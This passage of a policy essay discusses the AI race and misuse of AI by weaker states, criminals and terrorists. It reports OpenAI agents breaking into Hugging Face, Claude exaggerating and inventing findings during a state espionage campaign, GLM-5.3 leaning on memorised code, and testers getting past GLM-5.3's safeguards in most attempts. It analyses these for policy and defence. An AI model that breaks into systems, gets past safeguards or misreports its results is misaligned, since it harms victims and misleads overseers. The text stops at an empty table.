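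A national model costs more, but it may be worth having for a government that fears foreign suppliers will cut it off or wants to use AI in ways they forbid. The Emirates also tried this in 2023, when a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, an open-weight model that for a time ranked first on a Hugging Face leaderboard. A model like this can do much of a government's routine work even if it is well behind the frontier.

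Theft saves most of the cost of research, but only a thief with enough chips can make full use of a stolen model. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), notes that even China might lack the computing power to compete if it had the same models as the United States. Pakistan did benefit from stolen nuclear technology. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took uranium-enrichment designs home from his job in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan wanted the bomb because India had defeated it in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union had little to do with that decision.

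A state with some capability can also deploy it before understanding it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, this makes sense for a laggard that greatly fears losing but still has a chance of winning. The Soviet Union, behind the United States in missile submarines, rushed its first nuclear-powered one, K-19, into service. In July 1961 the cooling system failed in one of its reactors, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks.

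Weaker states and armed groups could make any of these choices without a race between the leaders, although a race can make some of them more attractive. The rivalry would matter more directly if a state attacked the leader's AI projects to slow them down, or built other weapons to make up for being behind.

### Sabotaging the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that great powers would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

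Like Aschenbrenner, they start from the fear that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear power. Other states could not rely on that country's promise to use the technology peacefully, and an intelligence explosion might leave them little time to catch up. Losing control of the AI would endanger the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is feasible. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A threatened state could start with espionage and cyberattacks, then move on to physical attacks if the rival continued. If each side expects sabotage, each has a reason to avoid the most threatening kinds of development. *Superintelligence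 Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

In a simple model, a frightened state sabotages a rival's project when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the loss it expects from a war that sabotage might start. Let *q* be the chance that the project will leave the state at the rival's mercy, *L* the loss if that happens, and *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it. Let *w* be the chance that sabotage starts a war, and *C* the loss from that war. The state attacks when *sqL* is greater than *wC*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 100, *C* is 150, *s* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.1. The expected loss from war is then 15. If *q* is 0.5, sabotage avoids an expected loss of 20, so the state attacks. If *q* is 0.3, sabotage avoids an expected loss of only 12, so the state holds back.

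For most small states, *s* is low because they lack the means. *L* may be low as well, since they already live at the mercy of stronger countries. Russia, by contrast, has a nuclear arsenal that gives it independence it could lose, and it has no frontier developer that might catch up. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it gave up hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models. The race would create this motive, since the reason to attack would disappear if the leader stopped trying to build superintelligence.

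Historical precedents are less encouraging for a weak state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In the last two cases, the stronger side attacked the weaker one. North Korea had already tested a nuclear device and went on to test more despite the sabotage.

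In 2026, a weaker country put American-owned data centres out of action. The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reported that the Emirati stock market closed for two days. The damaged sites were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran claimed in July to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles.

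Iran's strikes show that a country with no frontier AI can disable an AI leader's computers when they are within range. The strikes are poor evidence that fear of superintelligence leads to sabotage, because the sites ran banking apps and corporate services, and Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so it had less reason to fear escalation.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

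Critics of MAIM doubt that it would work as nuclear deterrence does. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack clearly crosses a line that calls for a response, and that AI development has no equivalent. Delaney adds that a leader could expand its computing power in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They also think vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice the grid collapse, while AI could take over research gradually inside a company.

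Speed is another difficulty. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that outsiders must be able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months or years. But if the process took many years, rivals could probably keep up and would have less reason to attack. The threat of sabotage therefore makes most sense at intermediate speeds, when a lead can become decisive but rivals still have time to react.

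Even a believable threat of sabotage might not persuade the leading country to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the leader might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because a leader that continued would have to spend heavily on protection and would have a reason to choose less alarming methods. This is plausible, but it means the threat might only slow the leader.

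*Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But data centres that a rival government can break into are also easier targets for thieves, including those working for weaker states.

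Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the country seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They add that many objections to MAIM, such as the risk of attacking on bad intelligence, are objections to the race itself. They have a point, because states might consider sabotage even if nobody had written a strategy for it. But this does not show that organised threats would make war less likely.

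Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, and Delaney acknowledges that the events affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. For weaker states other than Russia, the combined chance should be much lower.

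Others would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the calculation above, a state that expected to survive someone else's lead would have a lower *q*, and so less reason to attack.

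### Other weapons as a substitute

A country that cannot match the leaders in AI might turn to cheaper weapons to offset their advantage. Officials and scholars made the same prediction about countries without nuclear weapons and called chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb".

Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested whether chemical and biological weapons were substitutes for nuclear weapons or complements to them. They used new data on which countries had pursued or possessed chemical and biological weapons over time. A country seeking one kind of weapon would have less need to seek another if they were substitutes, while the same countries would tend to seek several kinds if they were complements.

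Horowitz and Narang found that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were generally complements while countries were still pursuing them. This suggests that states do not simply settle for the cheapest weapon, and that a state that feels threatened enough to want one kind often wants the others too. But countries that acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in the other kinds, and some gave them up. Britain, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and gave up its chemical and biological weapons in the mid-1950s. The nickname "poor man's atomic bomb" therefore has some truth in it, because a nuclear arsenal seems to remove part of the reason for wanting other weapons.

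In *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi (2021) disputes the data, calling them "threat inflation". American officials had long exaggerated how many countries had chemical and biological weapons. In 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, said that 23 foreign countries had confirmed or suspected chemical weapons programmes. Inspectors later found that Libya's suspected biological programme had never existed, and that Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes about a decade before the American-led invasion of 2003.

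Such errors could affect the first finding in particular. Officials who suspect a country of one secret programme may also be quick to suspect it of others, and the inflated data would then make the weapons look like complements even where they are not. Poor Toulabi concludes from his own data that chemical and biological weapons never spread widely and that poorer countries were not especially drawn to them. In his account, states' decisions depended on conflicts at home, threats from abroad, and legal and moral limits. Iraq, for example, used chemical weapons in the 1980s against its own Kurdish population and against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons for Iraq to offset.

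Horowitz and Narang found that nuclear states tend to lose interest in other weapons of mass destruction, but the Soviet Union was an exception. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons and did not need a cheap substitute for them when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, yet it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

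Rivalry was part of the Soviet motive. Soviet scientists had warned their leaders that the country was falling behind the West in modern biology. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own biological weapons work. President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme in 1969. This false belief helped to sustain the Soviet programme, though the Soviet Union, which broke the ban, was a superpower rather than a weaker state or armed group.

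North Korea is a better example of a weak state using a powerful weapon to offset its weakness. War on the Rocks quotes two leading scholars of nuclear weapons as saying that, according to most academic theories, "North Korea was never supposed to get the bomb." It was thought too poor, and its style of government was thought to be bad at running large technical projects. But it faced much stronger enemies and was losing the protection of the Soviet Union, which recognised South Korea in 1990 and collapsed the next year. Libya's experience gave North Korea another argument for keeping its weapons. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to dismantle his chemical and nuclear programmes, and in 2011 rebels overthrew him with the help of NATO air strikes.

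North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, fifteen years after the American–Soviet arms race had ended, so that race cannot explain why it still wanted one. Sanctions also leave North Korea short of money, which gives it a reason to hack that is unrelated to the AI race. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. A model that was better at breaking into computers would be useful to them whether or not the United States and China were competing.

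These cases suggest that a technological gap alone rarely drives a weak state to seek dangerous weapons. The gap is more likely to do so if the state also has a powerful enemy and no reliable protector. An AI race could create more such cases by making existing enemies much stronger, especially if their leaders talked about using that strength to dominate others.

### Criminals and terrorists

Most criminal groups want money, and causing mass harm makes it harder to get. In May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast, shut it down because of an attack by a gang called DarkSide. DarkSide announced that it wanted to make money and not to create problems for society, and within days it said it was closing. A similar gang would welcome AI that helped it find victims and break in faster, regardless of who led in frontier AI. Competition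 would still affect such gangs if banks and hospitals defended themselves with better AI, because the gangs would then need better tools just to earn as much as before.

A few groups have wanted mass harm for its own sake or as part of a larger plan. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with wealthy supporters and trained scientists, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and that only his followers would survive it. The cult's biological attacks failed, but in March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Asahara's beliefs and his hostility to the Japanese state, which was then investigating the cult, are enough to explain the attack without reference to a technology race.

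Al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons came from its war against the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence discovered that Osama bin Laden had earlier met a nuclear scientist, according to the CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's counterterrorism centre.

People can easily misread who wants such weapons and why. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. They included phrases such as "Death to America", and officials feared that foreign terrorists were responsible. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested that conclusion or established his motive.

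Terrorist groups compete with one another for recruits and attention, and one might seek a more shocking weapon to outdo another. That competition would continue even if every frontier AI developer stopped work. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, quotes two technologists who say that bad actors and rogue groups want "to create broad harms, gain wealth, or destabilize society". Such groups and individuals could have any of these aims without caring who is ahead in AI.

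The economist Kenneth Rogoff warned in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (August 2026) that it was "only a matter of time" before rogue states and terrorist groups tried to use open AI models to develop biological weapons, new toxins or dirty bombs. He argues that the United States and China are putting speed before safety in the AI race, and that the spread of open models makes the danger worse. In his account, the race gives these actors better means, but he offers no evidence that it gives them a motive.

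The record of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda supports Rogoff's prediction that some terrorists will try. It gives less support to his prediction about rogue states, because they have territory and governments that others can punish, and they have sometimes abandoned weapons that outsiders were sure they still had. Whether AI would help an attempt succeed is a separate question. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that current models already raise the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* compares its own estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers with those of six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. It stresses that such estimates still need better evidence.

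## Whether commercial competition puts those capabilities within their reach

A gang that wants better hacking tools cannot train a frontier model, and neither can most governments. The capabilities they can get depend on what competing AI companies sell, give away or fail to protect.

### From a coding product to a free hacking tool

Z.ai set out to improve its model's programming. The company writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. It adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. Z.ai still treated hacking ability as a selling point and published scores for it at the launch.

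A trailing company has trouble charging for a closed model when customers can buy a better one from Anthropic. If it gives the weights away, developers can use the model for the cost of running it, and some may later pay for the company's hosted service. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Free weights therefore threaten the leaders' best business, and criminals can download them too.

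Z.ai did see the danger. On 14 August it postponed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that it published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The controls were weak in simulated tests, where Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

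Open models are also cheap to run. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices matter most to criminals who attack many small victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack brings in $2,000 and one attempt in 100 succeeds, so each attempt is worth $20 on average. The criminal would lose money at $85 or $46 an attempt but profit at $1.19. A cheaper model may succeed less often, but at $1.19 an attempt the criminal would still cover the cost if only one attempt in 1,600 succeeded.

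An actor still has to own or rent the hardware to run an open model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer. That obstacle may not last long, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects an underground market in access to open models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. Actors banned by the developer of a closed model can already get access through the resellers that Chinese companies used for distillation. A thief who copied a leading developer's weights would not have to wait for an open model.

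### Cheaper computing and who benefits from it

Dangerous capabilities would spread even if every company kept its weights secret, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips deliver more computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result.

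Over time, better hardware provides more computing for each dollar a developer spends on training, and better algorithms get more performance from that computing. Reaching a given level of performance therefore costs less, and more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same spending also buys higher performance (the performance effect), so a leader that spends far more than anyone else keeps its advantage and is usually the first to discover each new capability, including the dangerous ones.

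Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that image-recognition algorithms halved the computing they needed every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. Through falling costs alone, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget could match the leader's result after four halvings, or about 26 months. The top Chinese developers have roughly a sixteenth of the compute of the top American ones, yet they trail by only six to nine months.

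This estimate is crude, because language models may have improved faster than image classifiers and no company spends all its compute on training one model. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that trailing companies catch up mainly by other means, such as published methods, experienced staff and distillation. A criminal group with no training budget would wait far longer than 26 months if it had to train its own model, but it no longer has to once a trailing company releases its weights. The access effect would probably spread a capability eventually, so commercial competition mostly affects how soon that happens.

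Leading developers can use their head start to build defences before weaker models catch up. But a better model does not by itself make an older one less harmful. A model that can break into a hospital's outdated computers will still be able to do so until the hospital improves its defences.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the delay between closed and open models as they measure China's lag, by comparing the release dates of equally able models.

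| Measured by | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figure for July comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.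 The range of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

The table does not show a steady trend. AISI found that the delay in cyber ability had shrunk since 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two use different tests. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI uses its own tests, which should be less vulnerable to this problem. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the most out of them.

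None of these figures applies to biology. AISI says its results support no conclusions about abilities other than hacking, and the general figures come from indexes that combine many kinds of task.

### Whether a downloadable model matched Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. If open models trailed by four to seven months, an open model should have matched it between August and November.

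AISI did not make this forecast, and warned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But AISI official Andrew Strait said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

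The weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic gains when people see a rival's open model as dangerous, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how close that rival had come to its own best work.

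Other testers put GLM-5.3 further behind. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, it matched the best closed models from six to seven months before August, which means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. NIST estimated a lag of about four months, or April, but it was comparing GLM-5.3 with leading American systems in general.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks in simulated networks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of its apparent skill may therefore be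 recall, which would help less with software it has never seen. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

Z.ai chose a harder comparison, Mythos 5, which is a later model than Mythos Preview. The table gives the company's own scores, which nobody had independently verified when CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported them in August.

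| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and confirming they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning known flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at the more dangerous skill of exploiting them.

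A downloadable model therefore came close to Mythos Preview within the predicted months, but only on one narrow measure in a test run by Anthropic. None of these outside tests found it equal in all areas. A better comparison would use AISI's simulated networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a harder attack in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

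Competition among the leaders weakened Anthropic's restriction sooner than open models did. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the 32-step attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That roughly matches the newer Mythos Preview's success rate, only about three months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to sell openly. AISI and CAISI tested such models with their safeguards switched off, so an outside actor would also have to get past the filters and monitoring on the public versions.

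The leaders' filters may also slow the spread of hacking skills to trailing companies. The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak at building exploits because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, and Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests. This is speculative, since researchers dispute how much such distillation contributed to K3. GLM-5.3's progress also shows that a company can develop these skills in a model through its own training.

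### Misuse so far

Public evidence of what outside actors have done with AI comes mostly from the companies whose models they used. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each operation. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

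The break-ins might have succeeded without AI, even though AI did a high share of the work. A well-staffed intelligence service could have done much of the same work by hand, more slowly. China is also one of the two leading states in AI, so the case is limited evidence about what weaker states could do.

An earlier case is more relevant to small groups. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic thought AI had let one person do the work of a team. If so, AI mainly replaced accomplices, which could matter a great deal to a gang that struggles to find skilled members.

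Financial Express reports that Anthropic, in a September 2026 report, said it had disrupted attempts to use Claude for biological weapons research and for missile and armed-drone software. The company also said it had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukrainian government and military targets. These cases show that people with dangerous aims try to use commercial models, but it is unclear from them how much more Claude would have helped than a search engine or an ordinary programmer.

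There are fewer documented cases involving open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used an open model from Alibaba to write some of its commands. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military hacking group. Such a group could easily have written these routine commands itself, so the model probably added little to the attackers' capabilities.

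Few cases are known, perhaps because they are hard to detect. Anthropic can study a suspicious customer's requests, but Z.ai cannot see what people do with a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own machines. An attack planned with an open model looks much like any other until investigators find traces of the model in malware, or learn of its use from a captured computer or an arrest. GLM-5.3 had also been available for only about three months by late November.

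### A trial with novices in the laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, on written biology tests, AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and giving advice about laboratory problems. Such advice helps a terrorist only if it makes them more successful at practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial by the research group Active Site, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

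These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and a six-point gain would almost double the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

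The participants used models from mid-2025, and by late 2026 the best ones were far more capable. The trial is less dated for outside actors, though. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year in general ability, people can now download models at least as capable as those in the trial. The result is therefore a rough minimum for how much free models can now help a beginner. A trial with a 2026 model would be more useful, especially if it included people with some scientific training, because a group with trained scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo had, might gain more from good advice than complete beginners would.

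### Whether openness helps defenders as much

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system able to stop one such attack can stop millions more. A defender can also run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to an AI company, and nobody can withdraw the model during an emergency.

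Z.ai also argues that, in fairness, small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its model. Saxe similarly complains that Anthropic kept Mythos from most defenders just as attackers were gaining access to open models nearly as good as those of the leading companies.

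Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing early access to a model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before any similar open model was available. This supports the case for giving defenders strong AI, but it does not show that they need open weights, because Anthropic did not release the model's weights. Controlled access works less well for those it leaves out, such as the maintainer of a small project or a hospital in a poor country.

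Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find a software flaw and publish a fix at once, and five months later an open model that can exploit the flaw is released. An organisation that updates its software within three months is safe, while one that takes a year is exposed for seven months. Publishing the fix can also help attackers. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

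The Next Web also quotes Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, who thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during an attack, but most hospitals do not. Open models therefore help skilled defenders a great deal, while the weakest targets depend on software suppliers to find flaws and install fixes for them. If suppliers installed fixes within days of finding a flaw, a delay of four to seven months would be ample for newly discovered flaws, but not for old systems that nobody updates.

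Defence is much slower in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so heavily that defenders could not make up the difference even with a better model. Helping both sides equally could therefore still leave people less safe. Developers could keep many of the benefits of openness by releasing the weights of models that are good at programming but have little knowledge of dangerous biology, provided that testers could confirm this before release.

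## Whether leaders can slow down without losing to less careful rivals

If the leaders slowed down, trailing companies would have less new work to copy, and dangerous capabilities might spread later, but those companies would also have a chance to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on American companies to slow down anyway, but not so much that the United States would lose its lead.

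### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for writing in September. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

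When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little use for the extra time, because models then were too weak to show how powerful systems go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Some banks already host their regulators this way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would require government help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's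 speed?* describes four levels of such agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The lead over China matters most for the second step, when democracies would be slowing down without China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei accepts this limit. He therefore also wants a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He asks for tighter chip controls and action against smuggling and distillation. The New Indian Express objects that he wants the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. Both are possible if China depends heavily on American chips and models, because the United States could then slow China more than it slowed itself.

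### How much China gains by following

The most detailed estimate of that dependence comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk explains the method. IFP uses past improvements in AI from added compute to estimate that the top American companies' 16-fold compute advantage should by itself put them about 13 months ahead of the top Chinese companies. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven months Epoch AI measured.

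The match is encouraging, but other pairs of numbers would fit just as well. Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so if every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, which at this rate gives a lead of about ten months. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. That gives a lead of seven and a half months, and distillation would then explain almost nothing. IFP's ratio is the most relevant of the three because it compares leading companies, which are the ones that train frontier models. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that the figure of 6.5 months for distillation rests on little evidence.

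ChinaTalk suspects that the true benefit of following is larger. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind another to save energy. Specialised training data, for example, may cost far less a few months after the leaders first buy it. A follower can also learn from published research, find out which methods worked, or steal information that isn't public.

### Holding models back or limiting compute

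In one of the two slowdowns ChinaTalk considers, American companies keep developing at full speed but hold each new model for an extra six months of safety testing. ChinaTalk puts the true American lead at nine months and the publicly visible lead at seven. The extra delay would at first cut the public lead to one month. But Chinese companies learn from new American models, which would now reach them six months later, so they would probably fall back again. The table shows where the leads would settle, depending on how much of the delay carried over to China.

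| Share of the six-month delay that carries over to China | True lead, including unreleased models | Lead among released models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 1 month |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months |
| All | 15 months | 7 months |

ChinaTalk expects the true lead to hold and perhaps widen. American companies would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese companies. The drawback is that frontier development would not slow down, because companies could still use their unreleased models to build stronger ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

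A limit on compute would slow that process but reduce the lead more. The next table applies IFP's figures to increasingly strict limits, on the assumptions that each halving of the American advantage means losing 3.25 months of progress and that distillation always closes half of the lead that compute alone would give. The second assumption is reasonable because a company has less to gain from copying a model only slightly better than its own.

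| American advantage in compute | Progress given up | Lead with distillation | Lead without distillation |
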